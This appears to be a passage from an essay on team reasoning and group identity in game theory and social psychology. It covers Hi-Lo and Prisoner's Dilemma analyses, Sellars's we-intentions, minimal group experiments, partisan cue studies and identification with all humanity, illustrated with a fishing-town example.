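People find Hi-Lo easy. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two Hi-Lo games for money. In one, High paid ten times as much as Low, and in the other the ratio was 10 to 9. In each game, 54 students chose High. The puzzle is why the choice that nearly everyone finds obvious is rational.

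### Asking what we should do

Team reasoning means asking "What should we do?" and then doing one's part. Gold and Sugden set it out as an argument that each member of a group can go through:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants the group's objective achieved as fully as possible.
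4. It is common knowledge that one particular combination of actions achieves it best.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Gold and Sugden use "identifies" in a stronger sense than it has in ordinary talk of group identity. For them, people identify with a group if they think of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. The old net-maker who says "we had a bad winter" thinks of the town as "we", but she may not think of it as an agent.

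If steps 1 to 4 are true of Tom and Aino, Tom can conclude that he should go to High without first estimating p. Step 3 already gives them the same aim, but without step 2 their reasoning is circular again. The conclusion in Hi-Lo therefore needs both shared values and a shared "we", as separate premises.

The argument also bears on whether "Tom should keep his boat in" follows from "we should close the harbour". Bacharach thought it follows logically, since anyone who believes that we should both keep left when we meet has to accept that they should keep left themselves. That seems right for two people who both see the question as theirs. It is much less clear for Tom if the other crews don't see the question as theirs, and step 2 excludes that case.

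### A "we" between people whose interests conflict

In Hi-Lo, two people share their aims and may lack a "we". The reverse can also happen. Suppose that the herring are spawning, and that Tom and Aino must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to stay in port or go out:

| | Aino stays in | Aino goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Tom stays in | 3, 3 | −4, 4 |
| Tom goes out | 4, −4 | 1, 1 |

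If Aino stays in, Tom gets 4 by going out and 3 by staying. If she goes out, he gets 1 by going out and −4 by staying. Going out is better for him either way, and the same is true for her, so both go out and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying in. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which staying in port is cooperating and going out is defecting. Tom and Aino don't share values in the relevant sense, since the outcome Tom likes best is the one Aino likes least.

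Now suppose that a share w of all skippers identify with the pair they find themselves in. They value its average payoff, and they stay in. The rest ask what is best for themselves and go out. If one skipper's outlook tells us nothing about the other's, there are three cases:

| Who identifies with the pair | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both skippers | w² | 3 |
| Only one of them | 2w(1 − w) | 0 |
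| Neither | (1 − w)² | 1 |

The middle row is 0 because 4 and −4 cancel out. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 3w² + (1 − w)², or 4w² − 2w + 1. If everybody went out, the average would be 1. The difference, 4w² − 2w = 2w(2w − 1), is positive only if w is above 1/2. When w is below 1/2, the pair would do better on average if skippers who identify with the pair went out like everyone else. The average is lowest, at 0.75, when a quarter of skippers identify, because lone cooperators are then common and successful pairs are rare.

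This calculation evaluates the rule "stay in if you identify with the pair" before anyone knows which skippers identify. If Tom took his own identification as given, he would expect an average of 3w from the rule and 1 from everyone going out, so his threshold would be 1/3. It would be lower because he would no longer count the case where Aino stays in and he doesn't. The theory uses the higher threshold because it evaluates the rule for the pair as a whole.

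Even when w is above 1/2, skippers who identify may do worse than the 1 they would get if everybody went out. If w is 0.6, the average is 1.24, but a skipper who stays in can expect only 0.2, while one who goes out can expect 2.8. Skippers who stay in can expect more than 1 only when w is above 5/7. Between 1/2 and 5/7, they make the pair better off on average but are worse off themselves.

If Tom and Aino both identify with the pair, they acquire the common aim of a high average payoff for the pair. But that aim comes from identifying, and as individuals they still want incompatible things.

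### Seeing the duck or the rabbit

Bacharach (2006) argued in *Beyond Individual Choice* that w depends on how people frame a situation. A frame is the set of concepts someone uses to think about the situation, and only a person whose frame includes "we" can ask what we should do.

Tom might first notice that he and Aino are in the same position and that both staying in beats both going out, so the decision looks like a problem for the two of them. Or he might first notice that Aino could go out while he stays in port, leaving him with −4, so she looks like an opponent. Bacharach compared this to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. Neither view is a mistake, and Tom can switch between them without any change in the payoffs. So two people with the same interests and the same group membership could behave differently because they noticed different features of the situation.

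Bacharach expected players to think in terms of "we" fairly reliably in Hi-Lo and less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This would fit a review by David Sally, cited by Gold and Sugden, which found that typically between 40 and 50 per cent of strangers cooperate when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously and for money. It would also explain why some people find it obvious that cooperating is rational while others are just as sure that defecting is. But the match is weak evidence, since one can always choose a value of w that gives the observed rate of cooperation. A real test would have to vary the frame while keeping the payoffs constant, as researchers have tried to do in some laboratory experiments on group membership.

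Bacharach holds that people don't choose their frames, because they can only weigh options from within one. In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, Gold (2014) separates three steps: people have to notice a consideration, take it to be relevant, and act on it. In the 1980s, some shoppers never noticed that an orange came from South Africa, some noticed and didn't care, and others cared and didn't buy it. Similarly, Tom might see that he and Aino could act as a pair but decide against it. Bacharach thinks psychological processes take a person through these steps, while Robert Sugden leaves more room for choice because he thinks the person also has to endorse team reasoning.

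Theorists of team reasoning also disagree about how much risk a team reasoner should take. Bacharach's team reasoners do what is best for the group in expectation, even if some of them end up exploited. In one standard version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 1 if both defect. The average is 2.5 when only one player cooperates and 1 when neither does, so anyone who cares about the average should cooperate even if certain that the other player will defect. Bacharach could accept this, since he thought that group identification might explain why members of nationalist movements give their lives for the cause.

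Sugden wants to explain cooperation for mutual advantage, so he rules such cases out. On his account, people act on team reasoning only if they have reason to believe the others will too. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. This assurance can come from a public promise or from experience. If the boats from across the bay have stayed in every spring Tom can remember, he has some reason to count on Aino.

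I think Sugden's condition better describes what most people would accept from a neighbour, while Bacharach's better describes a soldier or a devoted parent.

### Where identity enters a model

Economists who want identity in a model need not mention team reasoning. The most influential alternative puts it in the payoffs. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, start with the usual idea that a person's utility depends on what they and others do, and add a term for identity:

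Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

Here Uⱼ is the utility of person j, aⱼ is what j does, a₋ⱼ is what everyone else does, and Iⱼ is j's identity or self-image. A second formula describes what self-image depends on:

Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, eⱼ, P)

The term cⱼ is j's way of sorting people, including j, into social categories such as "man" and "woman". The term eⱼ stands for j's own characteristics, and P for the prescriptions for how people in each category should behave and what the ideal member is like. People gain or lose utility depending on how well they and others live up to the prescriptions, and on the status of their category. Akerlof and Kranton use this to explain, for example, why graduates give money to their own university when it might do more good at another.

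In a later article, Akerlof and Kranton describe the training of officers at West Point in these terms. The US Army tries to change the cadets' preferences so that they share its goals and feel bad about themselves if they fall short of the ideal officer. The cadets acquire a new identity and new values together, which helps to explain why people confuse the two.

Suppose the town has a prescription that its skippers stay in while the herring spawn, and a skipper who breaks it loses k in self-respect. Going out then gives Tom 4 − k if the other boat stays in and 1 − k if it goes out. If k is above 5, he stays in whatever the other skipper does. If k is between 1 and 5, he stays in only if he thinks it likely enough that the other will. Aino, who does not think of herself as one of the town's skippers, might lose no self-respect by going out. Identity has changed what Tom wants, but he is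 still asking what he individually should do.

A second approach changes whose welfare counts. Let Tom give weight v to Aino's payoff and 1 − v to his own, and let her do the same for him. At v = 1/2, both care about the average, and the Prisoner's Dilemma turns into this:

| | Aino stays in | Aino goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Tom stays in | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Tom goes out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another Hi-Lo game. Tom should stay in only if he thinks the probability that Aino will do so is above 1/4, and he can't tell from the payoffs whether it is. Greater altruism would help here. Once v is above 5/8, meaning he cares considerably more about her than about himself, staying in is his best choice whatever she does. But *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) points out that no value of v makes any difference to the original Hi-Lo.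 Tom and Aino get the same payoff as each other in every cell, so any weighted average of their payoffs equals that same payoff.

Team reasoning changes who is doing the reasoning. Two skippers who each care about the pair's average still have to guess what the other will do. If they instead reason as a pair, and know that they both do, they can pick the best cell in the same table of numbers and each do their part. The group's objective need not be the average. Gold notes that Bacharach expected it to reflect some principle of fairness, and that Sugden requires it to benefit every member.

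### Intending something as one of us

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew a similar distinction between two kinds of intention. An intention has a content, which is what the person intends, and Sellars thought it also has a form, which can be individual or collective. Ruth might intend, either for her own part or as one of the townspeople, that the town should prosper. The content is the same in both cases, but the second intention has a collective form, which Sellars marked by attaching a small "we" to the word "shall".

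A person can intend something as a member of a group while personally wanting the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* gives the example of an American who intends, as a citizen, that the winners of the last election take office, but is personally horrified at the prospect. Similarly, Tom could lose the vote on the harbour and still intend, as a member of the town, that the council carry out the ban, even though he would personally love to see it fail.

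Sellars needed the distinction for his theory of morality. If two people both want everyone to be happy, their intentions cover everyone, but each person still has a private wish that happens to match the other's. For Sellars, people make up a community "by virtue of thinking of each other as one of us", and taking the moral point of view means willing the common good as a member of that community. On the usual reading of Sellars, a statement about what people ought to do expresses a we-intention, but *Sellars, we-intentions and ought-statements* (2021) defends a reading on which such a statement is about which intentions imply which.

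None of this requires a group mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), Sellars held that individuals have we-intentions, and that two people who intend to do something together have two intendings with one content. But people can only intend what is up to them, and Tom has no control over Aino's boat. He could intend to influence her, but that would treat her as one more thing to manage, like the weather. Sellars solved this by making the content conditional: each of us shall do it, if it is up to them. Tom can intend that without assuming he controls what Aino does.

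Other philosophers put "we" in the content of an intention. Schmitz, in *What is a mode account of collective intentionality?*, describes Michael Bratman's view this way because the intentions in Bratman's account take the form "I intend that we" do something. By contrast, Ferguson, in *We-Intentions and How One Reports Them*, defends the reading of Sellars on which the shared form belongs to the state of mind, not to its content.

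Matching intentions and beliefs do not by themselves make a team. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that I have a we-intention if I intend to do my part, believe that you will do yours, believe that you believe I will do mine, and so on. Gold and Sugden test this on a game in which two people want the same thing and a fight would be worse for both than giving way. For example, if boats from the town always take the last berth and boats from across the bay always back off, then Tom, from the town, intends to take it, Aino, from across the bay, intends to let him, and each correctly expects this of the other. It would be odd to say that they intend together that Tom should have the berth. Tuomela and Miller add conditions about joint goals that may be meant to exclude such cases, but Gold and Sugden find it unclear how these conditions do so. They think the account leaves out the reasoning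 that leads to the intention, which Tom and Aino each did alone.

Sellars's account also has a gap, because Tom can have a we-intention even if Aino has none. The form of his intention therefore doesn't guarantee a team. He still needs some reason to think that she sees things the same way, which is what w measures in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Could changed payoffs or beliefs explain the same behaviour?

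Many economists think that team reasoning is unnecessary. If Tom stays in port, the simplest explanation may be that he cares about Aino, hates to break a rule or would be ashamed to meet her afterwards. Ken Binmore argues that in that case Tom's payoffs were never those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they had been, he would have preferred to go out whatever Aino did, and a rational person does what they prefer. Binmore calls it "a wrong analysis of the wrong game" to conclude that cooperation is rational in a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

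This is a serious objection in the case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Enough shame or altruism can make staying in Tom's best choice, and an observer who sees only that he stayed in cannot tell which explanation is right. Gold and Sugden reply that Binmore simply assumes individuals are the only agents. In their view, the payoffs describe what Tom wants when he thinks of himself as acting alone, so they don't settle what he should do if he thinks of himself as part of a pair.

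Hi-Lo gives them a stronger reply, because the usual changes to the payoffs have no effect there. Some economists suppose that people dislike inequality, but Tom and Aino get equal payoffs in every cell. Others suppose that people return kindness. But if both go to Low, each is doing as much for the other as possible, given where the other has gone, so returning kindness gives neither of them a reason to leave.

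Identity utility is more flexible. If good skippers are expected to go to High, and Tom gains more than 1 in self-respect by going there, then High is his best choice whatever Aino does. But the formula would work just as well if the group prescribed Low, so the choice of High still needs explaining. The obvious explanation is that High is best for them together, and individual reasoning could not supply that step.

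The other strategy is to change the beliefs. If Tom thinks Aino is equally likely to go to either bank, p is 1/2 and he should go to High. Gold and Colman object that Aino could follow the same argument, in which case Tom should be certain that she will go to High, not think it only as likely as Low. In another theory, people reason to different depths. The shallowest choose at random, the next assume that everyone else chooses at random, and so on upwards, so everyone above the bottom level goes to High. In a third, people expect others to choose as they do. Tom would then treat his own choice as evidence about Aino's, although it has no effect on hers.

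Gold and Colman object that these theories explain the choice of High only by assuming that the players are less than fully rational. That may not matter to someone who wants to know what people actually do. Experiments have found some support for both the depths-of-reasoning theory and team reasoning, and Bardsley's result of 54 students out of 56 is compatible with either. Hi-Lo therefore shows that shared aims and individual rationality don't together give players a reason to choose High, but it doesn't show that people who choose High are thinking as a team.

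Team reasoning also relies on a belief that it does not explain. Tom no longer needs to know where Aino will go, but he needs to know that she identifies with the pair. This is an improvement, even if a sceptic could call both beliefs convenient assumptions. Believing that Aino will go to High helps Tom only with this choice of bank, whereas knowing that she sees them as a team would help him in any game with a single best outcome for the pair. Sugden's more recent theory lacks this advantage because it requires only that both players do better than they could guarantee for themselves. By that test, an established habit of meeting at Low would also count as successful team reasoning.

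There is also the question of whether Tom ought to identify with the pair at all. Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should cover which group people ought to act as part of. Bacharach and Sugden both denied that this kind of rationality could settle that, because it concerns how agents can achieve their goals and so applies only once it is clear who the agent is. To decide whether to join with Aino, Tom would have to judge by either his own goals or the pair's, and he would then already be treating either himself or the pair as the agent. Gold and Colman suspect that any good argument for identifying with a group will be a moral one, and some philosophers have used team reasoning as a basis for duties.

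## Experiments that separate shared preferences from membership

In Ruth's town, people who think alike also tend to be neighbours. If Karl does her a favour, it is hard to tell whether he does it because they both put the herring first or because they come from the same place. Experimenters can separate these explanations by putting strangers into a group that doesn't represent any values, or by finding people whose group has just taken a position they would normally reject, and then observing what they do.

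### Groups that stood for nothing

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) describes two series of experiments with schoolboys in Bristol. In the first, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The experimenters told each boy what kind of estimator he was, for example an "overestimator", but assigned the labels at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give any money to himself. The boys gave more to members of their own group.

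The second series tested what boys were aiming for when they awarded points, using 48 boys supposedly sorted by whether they liked the painter Klee or Kandinsky. One set of options ran from 7 points for a boy in one's own group and 1 for a boy in the other, through 13 each, to 19 for one's own and 25 for the other. The last option gave both boys the most points. The first put one's own group furthest ahead but gave its member 12 fewer points than the last. Tajfel and colleagues found that the joint total had no significant effect on choices and that profit for one's own group had some. The clearest influence was the wish to get ahead of the other group, even if one's own group got fewer points as a result.

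Self-interest cannot explain this, since no boy could pay himself, and neither can past conflict, since the groups had existed for only minutes. But shared preferences might still explain it. A boy in the Klee group believed that the other members shared his taste in paintings as well as his group, so he may have been rewarding their taste.

### Shared taste without a group

Billig and Tajfel (1973) varied shared preferences and group membership separately in *Social Categorization and Similarity in Intergroup Behaviour*. They told some boys, but not others, who shared their taste in paintings. In each case, they either spoke of groups or avoided the word. They assigned boys to groups by coin toss when they gave no information about taste.

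| | Boys know whose taste matches theirs | Boys know nothing about taste |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters speak of groups | Strongest favouritism | Weaker but clear favouritism |
| Experimenters do not mention groups | Slight favouritism | No basis for favouring anyone |

Shared taste made a difference, but being in the same group made the boys favour others much more readily. Billig and Tajfel remarked that just using the word "group" in the instructions seemed to change how the boys understood the situation. The result became one of the main supports for social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner (1979) later set out. On that theory, people partly define themselves by the categories they belong to, and when a category is salient they treat themselves and others as examples of it.

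The result shows that people can favour a group without thinking that its members share their tastes, but not that membership generally matters more than values. A liking for Klee is a weak substitute for the priorities that divide Ruth and Tom, because it doesn't require anyone to give up two winters' wages. A fairer test would have set membership of a meaningless group against a serious disagreement, for instance about religion.

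The coin-toss condition also has a flaw. Two boys put in the same group by a coin toss have the result of the toss in common as well as their group. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, points out that this problem applies to minimal groups generally, because being sorted together always makes people alike in some respect.

Deschrijver and Ramsey therefore left the groups out in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025). They ran seven preregistered experiments with more than 1,400 people in Britain. Participants estimated dots, chose between a Klee and a Kandinsky, or tossed a coin. They then learned one other person's result on the same task, and nothing else about that person, before allocating money. In the three experiments with the simplest measure, participants gave 43.1 per cent more to someone whose answer or coin matched their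 own than to someone whose result differed.

Another experiment compared the new procedure with the classic one. Both versions used coins, with 238 people in each, but only the classic version assigned people to groups. Ramsey describes the effects as qualitatively similar. This undermines the conclusion many psychologists had drawn from the 1973 experiment, that people have to be told about groups before they discriminate.

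However, the coin-toss result does not show that shared values explain discrimination, because two people whose coins both landed heads have no preference in common. Ramsey suggests that noticing any difference is slightly unpleasant, much as it is unpleasant to name the colour of the ink when the word spells another colour. Deschrijver thinks the reasons still need research, according to the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025). A defender of social identity theory could also answer that participants may have sorted themselves into heads people and tails people, which the experimenters could not prevent by leaving the word "group" out of the instructions.

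The new experiments complicate the 1973 finding. A group label is sufficient for favouritism but apparently not necessary, though Ramsey explicitly does not claim that groups are unimportant. *Mere Membership* (Dunham, 2018) proposes using minimal groups to identify the biases that come from membership alone. Given the new results, this works only if researchers first subtract the effect of mere similarity.

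### Expected favours and obliging participants

Favouring one's own group might also serve self-interest. If each boy expected others in his group to favour fellow members, he had a reason to do the same, even though nobody could repay him personally. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues developed this idea into the theory of bounded generalised reciprocity, which holds that people treat a group as a place where favours circulate and a bad reputation is harmful. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues) summarises the theory as saying that people approach a conflict of interests with a fellow member as if their interests were aligned, and expect the other person to do the same.

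Unlike Tajfel's, the theory predicts that people won't favour a recipient from their own group if the recipient doesn't know they share a group. They can still identify with the group, but they can't gain or lose any standing in it. *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2008) tested this by having people divide money with and without that shared knowledge, and found favouritism only when each side knew the other's group. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis of 212 results, is consistent with this. People cooperated more with their own group by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap was larger in games where each player's outcome depended on the other than in games where one player handed out money.

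*Cooperating if one's Goals are Collective-Based* (2007), however, reports an experiment in which stronger identification with a group made people cooperate more. The effect was greater among people who usually look after themselves than among people who are generous anyway. In the statistical analysis, the effect was explained by participants' sense of a collective self rather than by what they expected others to do. On this account, identifying with a group turns its goals into personal goals, so membership comes first and shared values follow. But the analysis relies on people's reports of their own expectations, which they may adjust to fit what they have just done. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, note that researchers have recently doubted whether the influence of identification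 can be separated from that of expectations. That is probably right for groups that last, because their members learn what people in the group do for each other.

Critics have also suspected that the boys were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. If an adult divides you into groups and then asks you to share out money between them, you may well conclude that the groups are supposed to matter. Tajfel and Turner replied that an experiment on the effect of groups has to mention them, which is true but doesn't answer the criticism. St Claire and Turner (1982) gave a better reply by asking people to predict how participants in such an experiment would behave. These people predicted more fairness than real participants show, so the real participants were probably not just doing what they thought was expected. The 2025 experiments face a similar criticism, since participants who know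 only one fact about a stranger may assume they are supposed to use it.

People's preference for their own group, even when it was assigned at random, has held up well across studies, though its size depends on how the group is presented. FORRT's textbook chapter *Minimal Group Effect* cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, in which the most consistent way to strengthen the bias was to make the group more salient, for example by presenting it as chosen instead of random. Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race children*, found the effect in their sample as a whole. It was unrelated to the same children's racial preferences, so favoring a randomly assigned group does not seem to be the source of racial bias. Exploratory analyses hinted that the effect might differ between racial groups. Most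 of the older evidence comes from a few rich countries, so the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* project proposed to test the effect in more than 50 nations, with over 200 people in each.

### Giving money to the people in the next room

Dividing other people's money costs the giver nothing. *Not Me or Thee but We* (Dawes, van de Kragt and Orbell, 1988) instead examines whether people would give up their own money for a group, and whether they did it for private gain, to satisfy their conscience or because of the group itself. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) reports the experiments in detail. In all of them, strangers made a single anonymous choice and then left one at a time, so nobody could reward or punish anyone afterwards.

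One experiment removed any private gain from giving. People in groups of nine drew poker chips, and the five in each group with blue chips could each keep $5 or give it up. A blue-chip holder got a $10 bonus if the other four all gave, whether or not that person gave, so each was $5 better off keeping the money. Without discussion, 28 per cent of blue-chip holders gave. When the groups could talk first, 24 out of 25 did.

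Conscience remains a possible explanation. Perhaps talking reminds people that they ought to be generous, in which case it should make them generous to anyone. To test this, the experimenters randomly split groups of 14 strangers into two rooms of seven. Each person had $6 to keep or give away, and a gift paid $2 to each of six other people. If everyone gave, each would end up with $12. The experimenters first told some rooms that their gifts would go to their own members, and others that their gifts would go to the other room. Three minutes before the decision, they switched the beneficiaries in half the rooms of each kind. Half the rooms had up to ten minutes to talk before any switch.

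| Beneficiaries announced at first | Beneficiaries in the end | Gave, no discussion | Gave after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own room | Own room | 38% | 79% |
| Own room | Other room | 30% | 59% |
| Other room | Own room | 45% | 32% |
| Other room | Other room | 20% | 29% |

Talking doubled the rate of giving when people thought throughout that they were helping others in their own room, but made much less difference when they thought throughout that they were helping people in the other room. People whose conscience led them to treat all strangers alike would not show this difference. Initial similarity among people in the same room would not explain it either, because they were assigned to rooms at random.

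The second row doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply favour their own group. After discussing how to help themselves, 59 per cent of people gave their money to the room next door, far more than the 32 per cent who gave to their own room after discussing how to help the other. Caporael and her co-authors note that the first announcement mattered more than who actually benefited. A natural explanation is that people in the first two rows had agreed on something and felt bound by it. Researchers have continued to argue about whether discussion works by creating a group identity or by getting people to make promises. Most of the table would fit the idea that people feel bound by promises made to others in the same room, and the experiment doesn't rule it out.

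The "super simple" game run by Caporael and colleagues also tests whether shared aims are enough to make a team. Five people had $5 each, and everyone would get $10 if all five gave up their money. All five therefore wanted the same outcome most, and each knew that the others did. This shared preference was not enough to make everyone give. Sixteen of the 25 participants did, and none of the five groups got the bonus. The lack of any bonus is less remarkable than it sounds, because there were few groups and, at that rate of giving, each would succeed only about one time in nine. But when five designated people in a group of nine faced the same incentives and could talk, all five gave in all 11 groups. Talking may have created a "we", or each person may simply have learned what the others were going to do.

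### Charity, envy and punishment

Economists have since put numbers on how a group changes people's concern for each other. In Chen and Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, participants joined groups either by their taste in Klee and Kandinsky or at random, and then played short games for money with a member of their own group or of another. Chen and Li estimated v, the weight a player gives to the other person's payoff, separately for players who were ahead and players who were behind:

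| Weight on the other person's payoff | Other group | Own group |
|---|---|---|
| When the player is ahead (charity) | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| When the player is behind (envy, if negative) | −0.11 | −0.01 |

People who were ahead cared 47 per cent more about a fellow member than about an outsider. People who were behind would pay a little to reduce an outsider's earnings, but this envy was 93 per cent weaker when the person ahead belonged to their own group. When paired with a fellow member, participants were also 19 per cent more likely to reward good behaviour, 13 per cent less likely to punish bad behaviour, and more likely to choose the option that gave the two players the most money in total.

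The way the groups were formed made little difference, so a shared taste in painting cannot explain most of the effect. Expected repayment is also a poor explanation, because the estimates come from players who moved second, when the other person had no moves left. The results don't show whether fellow members gave each other's payoffs more weight or reasoned as a team, since the estimates would be much the same either way.

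In this experiment, membership changed what people valued. Tom could care more about Aino's catch because the two had begun to think of themselves as crews of one bay. An observer would later find that they shared values and might assume they cooperate because of them.

### Following a party against one's own views

Outside the laboratory, people usually join groups whose views they like, which makes it hard to separate the effect of membership from that of shared preferences. Researchers can separate them when a political party takes an unexpected position. In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) showed American undergraduates proposals for a welfare programme, one more generous than any real programme in the country and the other harsher. Among students who judged by content alone, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. Other students also read which party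 supported the proposal, and the content then had almost no effect on their views. Liberals favoured the harsh programme if Democrats backed it, and conservatives favoured the generous one if Republicans did.

The students did not think they were following their party. They said they had based their views on the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government, although they readily believed that other people were swayed by parties. This suggests that asking people whether they hold a view because of their values or because of their group is a poor way to find out.

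Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used the real case of Donald Trump, who had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. They told some people in a national survey that Trump supported the liberal side of a policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and others that he supported the conservative side. A control group heard nothing about him. Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was Trump's. Strong Republicans moved readily, and so did people who called themselves conservatives, even though they should have resisted the liberal version if "conservative" described their policy views.

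Both experiments are evidence against the idea that people simply pick the party whose policies match their own, but they don't show that loyalty replaced values, because a party's endorsement is also information. If the skippers' association, which has looked after Tom's interests for years, endorses the harbour closure, Tom might reasonably conclude that it benefits skippers in a way he had missed. He would then change his mind about the policy without changing his priorities. This would also explain why people who knew little about politics were among those who followed Trump most, since they had the most to learn from a cue.

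Cohen tried to meet the objection by describing the programmes in detail, which left less for the students to infer. But his policies were extreme and unfamiliar. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, gave people substantial information about more ordinary policies and found that it usually affected their opinions at least as much as the party's position did. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, ran a larger test with 24 issues and about 4,500 Americans. Trump's or Biden's view often moved their supporters more than arguments did, but people responded to an argument about as much whether or not they had heard that their leader disagreed with it.

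So the evidence still supports the finding that people follow their party, but not the claim that partisans stop listening to arguments. It remains unclear why they follow it. To separate loyalty from information, an experiment would need a party endorsement that gave people no information about the policy, and it is hard to see how a sincere endorsement could do that.

### Liberals and conservatives who say "we"

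In *Ideologues without Issues*, Mason (2018) measured group identity and policy preferences separately in the same people. To measure identity, she asked people who called themselves liberal or conservative how important the label was to them and how often they said "we" instead of "they" when talking about others who shared it. To measure preferences, she asked about six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. She then asked how willing they would be to befriend, live next door to or marry someone from the other side.

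Identity predicted these answers better than opinions on the issues did. People with fairly moderate or mixed opinions could still want nothing to do with the other side if being a liberal or a conservative mattered enough to them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that political hostility is just disagreement about policy. But six issue questions are a rough measure of what people care about, and the identity questions may have picked up convictions that the issue questions missed. Since this was a survey and not an experiment, the hostility could also have come first and made the label matter more.

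Experiments have given conflicting answers about whether partisan hostility comes mainly from differences of opinion or from party identity. In *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, Orr and Huber (2020) described imaginary people to participants, varying party and opinions independently. Opinions affected participants' feelings more than party did, and the party label mattered much less once participants knew a person's opinions. Dias and Lelkes (2022), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, replied that opinions on well-known issues also reveal which side someone is on. After accounting for this, they found that party identity was the main source of the hostility and that opinions mattered largely as a sign of party identity.

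The dispute is about what people infer from a single fact. If Ruth learns that a stranger wants the harbour left open, she probably also guesses that he works on a boat. The political scientists are trying to work out how much of her reaction is to his preference and how much is to the group she thinks he belongs to, which she may not be able to tell herself.

### Identifying with all humanity

All these groups have outsiders whom members can treat worse. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012), in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, studied the widest human group. Their questionnaire has nine questions, each about people in one's community, Americans and "all humans everywhere". The questions include how often the respondent uses the word "we" for each group and how much the respondent wants to help each group when it is in need.

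People who identified more with all humanity knew more about humanitarian problems abroad, were more willing to give to international relief and valued the lives of Americans and foreigners more equally. McFarland and his co-authors then compared the identification scale with a standard measure of universalism, the value of understanding and protecting everyone's welfare. The two were related, but identification still predicted concern for people abroad after they controlled for universalism, and after they controlled for empathy and ethnocentrism. So identifying with humanity seems to be distinct from holding universalist values. The studies don't show that it causes people to give, because most of them measured identification without trying to change it.

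The questionnaire also mixes concern for other people with a sense of belonging to the same group. A person might pay for malaria nets because she thinks every life counts equally, without feeling close to the people who sleep under them. She would score high on the question about helping and low on the question about "we". Reese, Proch and Finn (2015), in *Identification With All Humanity*, found that the answers fall into two parts: seeing oneself as similar to other humans and being invested in what happens to them. Investment better predicted willingness to act against global inequality. Some of the scale's success may therefore come from concern that people would feel even if they didn't think of humanity as "we".

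## Whether belonging to a group is a reason in itself

People favour their own group, even one that a coin toss has just created, but they may have no good reason to. Suppose a storm breaks a town's sea wall and Karl spends his Sunday helping to mend it. When someone asks why, he says, "I'm from here." He might mean that coming from the town is itself a reason to mend its wall. Or his answer might be short for other reasons: the wall protects people's houses, his neighbours dug him out of the snow last winter, and he likes the company. In that case, only his values justify his helping, and coming from the town just explains why he was nearby when the wall broke.

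### Identities that already contain values

Some philosophers would reject this choice because they think a person's identity already includes values. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard wrote about practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. Her examples include being a human being, a woman or a man, a follower of a religion, a member of an ethnic group or a profession, and somebody's friend. Korsgaard thought that people can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, and that they answer by consulting these descriptions. On this view, a doctor who wants to go home while a patient is waiting has to ask whether she could leave and still think of herself as a doctor. If she couldn't, she has an obligation to stay.

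Charles Taylor made a related claim in *Sources of the Self* (1989): "To know who I am is a species of knowing where I stand." He thought that people who describe themselves as Catholics or anarchists, or as Armenians or Québécois, are reporting more than an attachment. In his view, these identities give them a framework for judging what is good and what they should oppose, and if they lost it they would no longer know what mattered.

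Both philosophers are describing something narrower than membership. The owner of the summer house is on the town's roll, but he doesn't value himself as a townsman. Even if each person's identity includes values, people with the same identity can still disagree. Ruth and Tom both value themselves as people of the town, but Ruth thinks such people look after the bay, while Tom thinks they keep the boats working. Two Québécois can disagree just as sharply about independence. Korsgaard and Taylor give good reasons to think that one person's identity and values are hard to separate, but no reason to think that a group must agree.

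### "Because I am an L"

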